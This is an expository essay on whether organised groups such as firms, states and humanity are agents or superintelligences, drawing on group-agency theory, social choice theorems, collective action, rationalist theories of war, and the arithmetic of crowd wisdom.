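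This is a useful account of how groups gain and lose ability, but it sets a low bar for superintelligence, since two people carrying a piano upstairs also have a capability that neither has alone. Bostrom's stricter definition rules out all of Weyl's examples, so they disagree partly about what "superintelligence" means. Weyl also cares less than Bostrom about performance and more about whether a system monitors itself and responds to information according to an internal logic. That is closer to a claim about agency, and it is much easier to defend for a corporation than for a market.

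*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, argues that civilisation is both superintelligent and aligned with human interests. It calls civilisation superintelligent because people and institutions solve more problems by combining their abilities, and aligned because civilisation increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which leaves each participant better off by their own standards. The chapter therefore proposes bringing AIs into this framework instead of building one AI to run the world.

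The chapter itself gives a reason for doubt. It suggests that James Madison, one of the framers of the American Constitution, in effect saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified that their values would not match those of the people under them. His remedy was to divide power among institutions that would check one another. This means people have to build and defend alignment, and that alignment can leave some of them out. The sale of an enslaved person was a voluntary exchange between buyer and seller, and slave traders followed prices as closely as any tin merchant. The Constitution protected slavery for more than seventy years, and Americans abolished it only after a civil war.

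## The view that firms and states can be agents but humanity is not

Madison's fear of large institutions makes sense only if an institution can have aims that the people under it don't share. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups form judgements and goals of their own, though most collections of people don't.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. None of the conditions requires a brain, so a group could in principle meet them.

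To judge whether a group is an agent, List borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer treats something as if it had beliefs and goals, and sees whether that helps to explain and predict what it does. This doesn't help with a volcano, but it helps a good deal with firms, which economists model as pursuing profit. List suggests that a firm may fit the textbook idea of a self-interested maximiser better than any human being does. Scholars also often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as players in a game. List argues that if social scientists can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to think it is one, which is the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in gravity.

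The pedestrians in a street fail the test. So do workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, because each person still decides individually. The households of Törbel that piled up logs together cooperated in this sense. Their village assembly came closer to being an agent, since it decided on rules and had an official to enforce them.

List allows for deep disagreement inside a group agent, so long as the group's overall behaviour still makes sense. That is hard to ensure, because majority voting, the obvious way to settle disagreements, can produce inconsistent group judgements even when each member's judgements are consistent.

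### How majorities contradict themselves

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law the defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain action (P) and the defendant did it (Q).

| | P: the contract forbade it | Q: the defendant did it | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
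| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic, but the court as a whole accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", so nobody can tell from its judgements whether the defendant should pay. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson seems to have noticed something similar in 1837. Pettit named it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that must take a position on several connected questions. A cabinet might decide by majority vote that the country can afford a deficit and that, if it can, it should spend more on schools, but then vote against spending more.

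A cleverer way of counting votes would not solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method can meet four demands at once, which List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, explains:

- The method works whatever consistent opinions the members hold.
- The group answers every question, and its answers are consistent.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the same standard applies to every question.
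- All members count equally.

The proof for three judges starts with a case where two accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under the last two demands, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must treat the three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. It also contradicts itself if it accepts none of them, because it has to answer every question and would then hold that P is false, that Q is false, and that both are true.

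The judges disagree about facts and law. A similar problem arises when people simply want different things, and Condorcet found it in 1785, the year of his jury theorem. Suppose that three directors of a firm are choosing whether to expand it (A), leave it as it is (B) or sell it (C). They rank the options as follows:

- Director 1: A, B, C
- Director 2: B, C, A
- Director 3: C, A, B

Directors 1 and 3 prefer expanding to standing still, and directors 1 and 2 prefer standing still to selling. Directors 2 and 3 prefer selling to expanding, although one would expect the opposite from the board's first two preferences. Whichever option the board picks, a majority would rather have another, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the board first votes between standing still and selling, standing still wins but then loses to expanding. If it first votes between expanding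 and standing still, expanding wins but then loses to selling.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), concerns methods for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such method satisfies all of these conditions:

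- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every election is meaningless, or even that circles are common. Suppose the directors were arguing only about how much to spend on a factory, and each had a favourite sum and liked other sums less the further they were from it. With an odd number of directors, majority votes would then always produce a proper ranking, with the middle director's favourite at the top. But a group may have more than one thing to argue about, and this is more likely the larger and more varied the group is.

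Giving up the last condition also has a drawback: it can let voters change the result by misreporting their preferences. Under the Borda count with four options, an option gets four points for each first place, three for each second place and so on. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. The first voter can make A win by pretending to like B least, which lowers B's score to 9 and leaves A's at 10.

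### What consistency costs

Real courts reach verdicts and companies make plans by giving up one of the demands, and each way of doing so has its own drawback.

A court can vote only on whether the contract forbade the action and whether the defendant did it, and let the verdict follow. Most of the judges answer yes to each question, so the court finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think that verdict is wrong. If the court votes only on the verdict, it respects the majority but can't give a reason for its decision, because most judges still accept each of the grounds for liability. List and Pettit emphasize the first method. They argue that a court whose verdict most of its judges reject has a view of its own, which nobody could infer from the views of its members.

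Voting on the premises also gives people a reason to lie. Judge 2 believes the contract forbade the action, but she can get the verdict she thinks right by voting against P. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen uses this kind of insincere voting to object to List and Pettit. He imagines a political party whose members all accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Most of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions, so as a precaution they also vote to deny the warming. The party ends up with a belief that all its members think is false. Moen concludes that an observer would do better to study the members than to treat the party as an agent.

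That conclusion seems too strong. A voter who knows what a party wants can predict that it will deny an inconvenient fact. But Moen is right that the party's professed beliefs may be a poor guide to what any of its members think. List and Pettit recognise this danger and want groups to give members incentives to be honest, or to build a culture in which members admire honesty. Moen replies that a theory of real groups shouldn't depend on unusually honest members.

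Delegation saves time and makes use of expertise, but it can produce decisions that nobody supports. Moen borrows an example from Franz Dietrich and List in which a firm must decide whether to launch a new battery. The engineers decide whether the battery is safe, and the sales staff decide whether the firm should launch it if it is safe. The engineers say it is safe, though they privately think it would lose money. The sales staff say a safe battery would be worth launching, though they privately doubt that this one is safe. The firm combines the two answers and launches the battery, even though every employee would have decided against it.

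A group can also let its earlier judgements settle later ones. If the three judges first accept P and then Q, they have to find the defendant liable. If they first vote against liability, they have to reject Q after accepting P, or reject P after accepting Q. The court can therefore reach either verdict without any judge changing their mind, and it can reach a verdict of not liable for two incompatible reasons. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls such outcomes path-dependent. They give power to whoever decides the order of the votes.

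Pettit prefers a more flexible method, in which the members notice the contradiction, talk it over and revise earlier votes until the group's judgements are consistent. The judges might re-examine the evidence on Q, for example. This is probably closest to what good committees do. But it takes time, and a member may have to vote for a judgement she doesn't personally accept, for the sake of the group. It doesn't stop her from bluffing, either.

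Requiring more than two thirds of the members to accept each statement avoids contradictions too. Suppose a group accepted P, Q and "not both" under this rule. Fewer than a third of the members would reject each statement, so those who reject at least one couldn't make up the whole group. At least one member would then have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But the three judges can't reach that threshold on any of the statements, so their court would be consistent but decide nothing.

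Some philosophers think List and Pettit rely too heavily on the theorem. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that its conditions do not naturally describe groups, and they question how widespread group agents are. Even if they are right, having intelligent and consistent members is not enough to make a group consistent, so a group that acts as one needs a procedure for staying consistent.

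### Applying the conditions

A large firm has such a procedure. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) says that a corporation's knowledge is partly in its databases and memos but mostly in the minds and skills of its staff. Much of its reasoning happens when someone proposes a decision and the appropriate colleagues check it against the firm's goals. The firm can also act, because it owns property, signs contracts and sues people. Kuipers takes the removal of Steve Jobs from Apple in 1985 as evidence that a big company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member.

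Kuipers accepts that some of Apple's managers could be described as simply having won a power struggle, but he thinks the struggle was also how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a person does. He doesn't extend the argument to tiny companies, which have no will apart from their owner's. A dictator's regime may act very consistently, but it falls short for the same reason, since, as Moen points out, the only mind involved is the dictator's.

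States have statistical offices and intelligence services to gather information, laws and budgets that express their goals, and police, tax collectors and armies to carry them out. But they are less coherent than firms, and they regularly contradict themselves. The American Congress sets spending, taxes and a limit on borrowing in separate votes, and sometimes the government can't obey all three. Congress has always resolved the conflict by raising or suspending the limit, often at the last moment, which is a case of revising an earlier judgement, as Pettit describes. The procedure can also break down altogether. In 1861 the United States had two governments, each with its own army, and it made little sense to ask what the country as a whole wanted.

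Humanity has no general procedure of this kind. Eight billion people have beliefs and goals, but nobody has the job of turning them into a judgement that anyone must act on. The United Nations General Assembly can vote, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can give binding orders, and List names it as a group that may well protect its consistency by requiring broad agreement. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the Council often has no judgement on questions that divide them.

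Humanity also does badly on Dennett's test. Nearly every government has joined the 1992 climate convention, whose stated aim is to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. An observer who treated humanity as an agent with that goal would have predicted falling emissions, but emissions rose for the next three decades. Treating each state and firm as a separate agent with a reason to free-ride would have given a much more accurate prediction.

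The protection of the ozone layer is a hard case for this view. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that damage ozone. Panels of scientists report on the state of the layer, and the member states can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a vote that binds even those who voted against. Together these look very much like beliefs, a goal and a capacity to act. The states are doing more than cooperating like the villagers with their logs, because as a body they can overrule individual members. It may be fairer to say that humanity is an agent where ozone is concerned and hardly anywhere else.

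### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If a corporation is an agent made by people, it could be called an artificial intelligence, and Kuipers does so more or less literally. He puts governments, unions and churches in the same "genus" as companies. All of them can outlive their members. Competition removes companies that fail to protect their wealth, so those that remain behave as though they wanted to survive. Kuipers denies that companies are people. In his account, they have no conscience because they can't feel guilt, and they have no imagination of their own, so Apple had relied on Jobs for it.

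*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human and are working to become more so by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute concerned with risks from AI, had objected that no organisation is as versatile as a person, since a company that is superb at drilling for oil is usually no good at composing music. He added that an AI could fill a warehouse because, unlike a human brain, it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

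The post answers the first objection by saying that an organisation needs only the skills relevant to its own goals. That sets the bar for intelligence far too low, because even a thermostat has every skill it needs. The answer to the second objection is sensible, since companies also own warehouses full of computers. One reader of the post pointed out that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another replied that they rule the world anyway.

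Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, rejects the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He accepts that corporations are superhuman at work that splits into many parallel parts. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it would have played little better than its strongest player could alone. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. A corporation also can't think faster than its staff. It can hire more people, but it can't redesign their brains, which do most of its thinking.

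Yudkowsky's other objection depends on two kinds of efficiency. A source of estimates is epistemically efficient relative to an observer who can't find predictable errors in it. Share prices are close to epistemically efficient for ordinary investors. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer who can't find a better way for it to reach its goals. A strong chess program is instrumentally efficient even relative to a grandmaster. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the grandmaster should conclude that the move is good.

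People don't give corporations that kind of credit, because corporate decisions that look foolish often are. A company's share price may jump on the day it dismisses the chief executive responsible for one. Investors may have known about the mistake for years without having any way to profit from correcting it. The commenter on the AI Impacts page who doubted that a market could design a nuclear plant concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

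The reply on the same page is that efficiency is relative. A company may look foolish beside the whole stock market, which draws on many more minds, and still outthink the people it deals with. The chess example supports this, because a program that is efficient relative to a grandmaster may lose to a better program. A supermarket chain probably knows better than any of its customers how much bread to stock, though a rival chain might find its mistakes. So the objection shows only that corporations are not superhuman compared with everybody else put together, which is the comparison that matters if the worry is about something nobody could stop.

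Neither side's case depends on whether corporations are agents. People have goals without being instrumentally efficient, so Kuipers can be right that Apple is an agent while Yudkowsky is right that Apple is often less shrewd than its cleverest employee. The Arbital entry does suggest that a firm's agency is uneven. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of going to prison, and directors rarely pursue the company's interests against those of all its employees and owners.

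People have also used the comparison to argue against worrying about AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote that when technology billionaires imagine a machine pursuing its goal regardless of the consequences, they are really describing capitalism. Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts the resemblance. He observes that Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on what they know. He denies that this makes the fear of AI absurd, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power stations is no reason to think that nobody will ever build a fusion power station.

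Corporations may be more useful as a record of how people have tried to control powerful agents they created, as the reply on the AI Impacts page suggests. The record is mixed. People wrote the laws that allow companies to exist and could in principle rewrite them, but Kuipers notes that companies now spend heavily to influence how people vote.

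## Two views of conflict

A company that lobbies against a law and the voters who want that law belong to the same society, but each side works to undo what the other does. Some writers take such conflict as evidence that a society is not one intelligence, since a single mind would have no reason to work against itself. Others think that societies owe much of their ability to rivalry, and even to war. Both could be right up to a point, because a contest can waste a great deal and still leave the survivors better organised.

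### Free-riding on a shared goal

People can fail together even when they all want the same thing. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, volunteers from a German university played a game in groups of four. Each player starts with 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so every token given returns 0.4 to each player, including those who gave nothing. If players give either everything or nothing, they finish with these amounts:

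| Players who give everything | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player gets back only 0.4 of a token for each token given, so giving all 20 leaves that player 12 tokens worse off than keeping them, whatever the others do. Four players who care only about their own tokens therefore keep everything and finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32 each by giving everything. All four understand the game, and cleverer players would reach the same result, only sooner.

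The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that most large groups are in this position, although scholars had often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it much as one person would. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not determine whether it is adopted.

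The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose a campaign costs $1,000 and brings an industry $10,000. If the industry has two equal firms, each gains $5,000, so it would be worthwhile for either to pay for the whole campaign. With ten equal firms, each gains $1,000, so a firm that paid for it alone would only break even. With a million small producers, each gains one cent. If one member is much larger than the rest, it may pay for everything while the others benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances.

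Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations took their dues out of the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives. The fines in Törbel worked the same way. But established groups find such incentives more easily than poor ones, and the unemployed have no jobs to withhold from non-members. Olson observed that consumers, taxpayers and the poor mostly remain unorganised, despite their numbers. Free-riding therefore affects whose problems a society works on, as well as how much it gets done.

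Olson's argument assumes that people care mainly about their own gains. But many people vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election, and players in public goods games often give more when they can punish free-riders. His argument is most convincing where contributing demands a lot and others can't see who contributes.

### Why states fight when a deal would be better

The two sides in a war want different things, but both could usually do better by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most explanations of war had failed to address why the sides fight instead.

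Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave A with 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and B with 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting, because it leaves B with more than 30.

More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer any division in which A's share lies between

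p − c_A and p + c_B

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, whichever side is stronger. If A's chance of victory rose to 90%, the range would move to between 80 and 100 but stay just as wide. So an imbalance of power can't by itself explain why two countries fight, though it can explain why one gets more than the other.

Fearon considered three reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. One is that leaders have private information about their armies and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. If A believes its chance of winning is 80% while B puts A's chance at 40%, A will demand at least 70 and B will concede at most 50. They could compare what they know, but a weak country gains by pretending to be strong, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

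The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates the difficulty. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. If they had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. To be believed, a leader has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, which can bring war closer.

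Another reason is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon compared them to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither has good reason to believe the other's promises.

Trust also fails when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for two years, and a war in the first year settles who gets the income from both years. A's chance of winning is 20% in the first year but will be 90% in the second, and a war still costs each side 10.

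- If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.
- If B waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year it could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so A can demand everything, and B's total is at most 100.

B therefore attacks, although both countries would do better under a peaceful deal. If B received 80 and A received 20 each year, B would have 160 in total, and A would have 40 instead of the 30 it can expect from war. A would promise this now, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word. B goes to war to avoid the worse deal it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. Fearon thought German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power made them more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubted that this fear alone caused the war.

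The remaining reason is that some prizes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, arose from a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon found this explanation less convincing than the others, because one side can compensate the other with money or concessions, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the throne would spare both sides a war. But if A lost the draw, it could still fight and expect 50 instead of nothing. The lottery works only if something stops the loser from fighting, so it faces the same problem of trust.

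In all these cases, a war destroys 20 even though both governments may have reasoned well. Someone who owned the whole territory would never spend 20 to decide which half to farm. This waste is a much better argument against treating humanity as one intelligence than the common complaint that people are foolish. Conflict alone doesn't rule out a group agent. Apple remained one firm throughout the struggle over Steve Jobs because the losers had to accept the outcome, but warring states often have nobody above them to end the quarrel.

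### Races that nobody wanted

Scott Alexander made a broader case in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", where he asked why societies keep arrangements that everyone in them dislikes. The title refers to a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god who demanded human sacrifice, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation.

He answers that competition can trap people. If one person gets ahead by giving up something valuable, his rivals must give it up too or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead and the valuable thing is gone. A factory owner may want to pay better wages but be unable to, because a competitor with lower costs would take his customers. Countries buy missiles that sit unused because disarming alone might invite an invasion.

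Alexander also imagined a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks or criticises either rule. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys out of fear of the others. Such a country is almost the reverse of a group agent, because its members all have goals and its behaviour serves none of those goals. Alexander personified Moloch to show how little will of its own such a society has.

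Alexander listed four things that have kept people out of the worst traps. People have had resources to spare. Physical limits have restrained them, so even a slave owner who cared only about profit had to let his slaves sleep. Firms have had to please customers and workers, and politicians have had to please voters. Finally, people have made enforceable agreements. Alexander feared that technology would remove many of the physical limits, use up the spare resources, and let firms profit without human workers.

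Alexander's bleakest conclusions depend on competition so fierce that nobody who holds back can survive, but much real competition is milder. A bakery that closes on Sundays may earn less than its neighbour for decades without going bankrupt. Alexander recognised that milder competition doesn't reduce people to bare survival, but argued that it still wastes effort, as when researchers keep using weak statistical methods because better ones would yield fewer striking results.

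In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply to an essay by James Evans and colleagues, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) questioned the habit of counting only the benefits of living in groups. He argued that societies have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He suggested that intelligence may have outweighed stupidity in the past, producing today's knowledge, and that the two may now roughly cancel out, but he said that nobody knows which story is true. His main evidence, the diminishing returns in academic science, is ambiguous, because returns would also fall if researchers had made the easier discoveries first. But he was right that a society's past achievements don't guarantee that its gains will keep exceeding its losses.

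### Selection between groups

In Alexander's traps, people who make sacrifices for the common good lose to people who don't. Competition between whole groups can instead favor cooperation, because a group full of free-riders may lose to one whose members help each other. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members were loyal and ready to help one another would have defeated other tribes.

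Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. The first has 80 cooperators and 20 free-riders, and the second has 20 cooperators and 80 free-riders. Helping others takes effort, so within each group cooperators leave 10% fewer descendants than free-riders. But the first group farms and fights better, so it doubles to 200 people while the second halves to 50.

In the first group, the ratio of cooperators to free-riders in the next generation is 80 × 0.9 to 20, or 72 to 20, so cooperators make up 78% of the group. In the second group, the ratio is 18 to 80, so cooperators make up 18%.

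| Cooperators | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| After | about 157 of 200 (78%) | about 9 of 50 (18%) | about 166 of 250 (66%) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group where most of them live has grown. If their share within each group had stayed the same, they would have reached 68% of the total. Competition between the groups therefore added 18 percentage points, and free-riding within them subtracted nearly two.

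The gain depends on the groups being different. If people had mixed until each group had 50 cooperators, neither group would have had an advantage, and cooperators would have fallen to 47% in both. Even in the first group, cooperators would be a minority after fourteen generations if the group kept growing and they had the same 10% disadvantage in each generation. For the gain to last, something has to keep the groups different or keep creating new ones that differ.

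Biologists have long disagreed about how often genes evolve in this way, since migration and marriage between groups reduce their genetic differences. Customs may evolve this way more readily. Newcomers often adopt local habits, which keeps neighbouring groups distinct, and a defeated people can take up the victors' institutions without dying out. Some researchers therefore expect war to have spread large-scale cooperation. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has tested this prediction against historical records.

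The cooperation that spreads may include cooperation in killing outsiders. A society can also become more cooperative on average without benefiting as a whole, because a war has killed the people who cooperated less. If the first group had stayed at 100 while the second fell to 50, cooperators would have risen from 50% to 58% of the population, but their number would have fallen from 100 to about 87.

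### How war built states

Olson thought force had often provided law and order where voluntary effort could not. A large population has the same difficulty paying for order as the players have filling the pot. A conqueror has a selfish reason to provide order, because people who expect robbers to take their harvest produce little that he can tax.

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, described how waging war led rulers to build states in Europe over several centuries. A lord who wanted to defeat his rivals needed soldiers, food and weapons. To pay for them, he taxed the people under his control, which required collectors and accounts, and he borrowed from merchants, which gave him a reason to help them prosper. He also had to disarm local nobles who could resist him. In trying to win wars, he unintentionally built much of a modern state,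 including tax offices, police and courts as well as an army.

In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. By the time Louis XIV died in 1715, borrowing for war had raised the national debt to about 3 billion francs, or about eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes that went up in wartime seldom returned to their old level, so the offices that collected them outlasted the wars.

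Tilly also describes a conflict between rulers and the people they taxed. Where ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Some of the institutions that now restrain governments came out of these struggles.

None of this made the rulers benevolent. Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it, and he thought many governments fitted the description. In an example he took from the historian Frederic Lane, a prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on soldiers and keeps 25 as tribute. The army is an expense for most of his subjects, but a few benefit from it. A merchant who pays 10 of those taxes, for instance, may still come out ahead if his foreign competitors have to pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets.

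Tilly admitted that the essay contained no evidence "worthy of the name". Its argument is easiest to make about the states that survived, but others also taxed, borrowed and fought, and then lost. He also did not expect the sequence to repeat everywhere, because a twentieth-century government that got its weapons from the United States or the Soviet Union could fight without making the same bargains with its own people.

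### Rivalry under rules

Madison's plan to divide power among institutions would let people compete for power without armies. In *Federalist 51* (1788), he argued that the main safeguard was giving people in each branch of government personal reasons, as well as legal means, to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, a senator who wants to be important has a reason to defend the Senate's powers against the president, even if she has no strong attachment to the constitution.

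Madison also considered a monarch who stands above the competition, a solution Alexander discussed more than two centuries later. He thought it precarious, because a power independent of society might side with an oppressive majority or turn on everybody. Most monarchs aren't above the competition, since they need to keep their generals loyal. Madison preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble.

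His design works less well when politicians in different branches are loyal to the same party. A senator from the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by defending the Senate. Checks stop good laws as well as bad ones, so they protect people from abuse more reliably than they help a society solve its problems.

Rivalry may have shaped human thought. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) proposed that the function of reasoning is to persuade others with arguments and to evaluate the arguments they make. Both skills are useful because people depend heavily on what others tell them and can easily be misled. The usual view is that people reason to find the truth, but this makes it odd that they reason so badly.

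On this view, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence on one's own side, makes sense. A lawyer who spent half her time building the opposing case would be a poor advocate. *Mandevillian intelligence* relates the idea to a division of labour. If two people disagree about where to dig a well, each can look for reasons to choose one site, and together they may cover the evidence faster than if both tried to be impartial. This works only if they judge each other's reasons more fairly than they choose their own.

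A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason illustrates the benefit. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. In a group, one person who sees why the 7 matters can explain it to the rest. According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10% of people get such problems right alone, but about 70% do when groups can exchange reasons.

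The puzzle has a definite answer, and nobody loses anything by accepting it. *Thinking together*, which studied whether discussion helps people recognise fake news, similarly gave its groups the shared goal of accuracy. Such results provide little evidence about disputes in which one side will lose money if it admits the truth. Mercier and Sperber also warned that people who prepare arguments for their existing opinions may keep false beliefs and choose whatever is easiest to justify. Disagreement is most useful when the people who hear it can reply. Researchers have looked for this benefit in politically divided teams of Wikipedia editors.

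### What losing costs and who enforces the rules

In both views, the results of conflict depend on who enforces the rules. In the public-goods game, a reliable fine of more than 12 tokens for keeping everything would make giving the better choice, even for selfish players. In the two-year example, a court that could hold A to its promise would remove B's reason to attack. But someone has to provide that enforcement, and a player who punishes a free-rider pays for it while everyone shares the benefit. Tilly's princes solved this problem by force, and their subjects then faced Madison's problem of how to restrain the enforcer.

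The results also depend on who loses from conflict and how much. Fearon's range of peaceful bargains exists because both sides lose something by fighting. He left aside wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought such wars very important. If each leader in the first example felt a loss of only 1 instead of 10, the range would shrink from 50–70 to 59–61, and a small misjudgement would be enough to miss it. Selection between groups also depends on some groups growing more slowly than others. If both groups had grown at the same rate, cooperators would have fallen from 50% to 48%.

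However, people will do almost anything to avoid losing if the consequences are too severe. A scientist who loses an argument can change her mind and go on working. A party that loses an election can usually stand again in a few years, so its leaders have a reason to accept the result. Like B, leaders who expect prison if they lose have a strong reason to fight now, because they can't trust the peace that would follow.

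## Are groups smarter than their members?

Groups are easiest to test when their members have nothing to fight over. Suppose a jar holds 100 coins, and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, which is closer than any single guess. In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton reported on a livestock show where 787 people had guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The middle guess was less than 1% off.

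### The arithmetic of crowds

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. The social scientist Scott Page gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to an identity that shows how much they cancel:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. For the coins:

- The crowd is off by 5, so its squared error is 25.
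- The three people are off by 20, 10 and 25. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375.
- The guesses lie 25, 5 and 20 away from 105. The squares of these distances are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350.

The identity holds, since 25 = 375 − 350. Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never greater than the average for its members, but it can easily be greater than the best member's. If the guesses were 110, 120 and 130, the crowd would be off by 20 and the first person by only 10. More diversity doesn't always help. If the third person had guessed 185 instead of 125, diversity would have risen from 350 to 1,950, but the average individual squared error would have risen from 375 to 2,575, leaving the crowd off by 25 rather than 5.

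Averaging also can't remove an error that everybody shares. Suppose people tend to guess 10 too low, and their guesses scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 50. The average of n independent guesses has an expected squared error of 100 + 2,500/n. This falls from 2,600 for one person to 200 for 25 people and 101 for 2,500 people, but it never falls below 100, so the average of eight billion guesses would still be about 10 too low.

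Condorcet's jury theorem is the matching result for yes-or-no questions. If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. Larger groups do better, but if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

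| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

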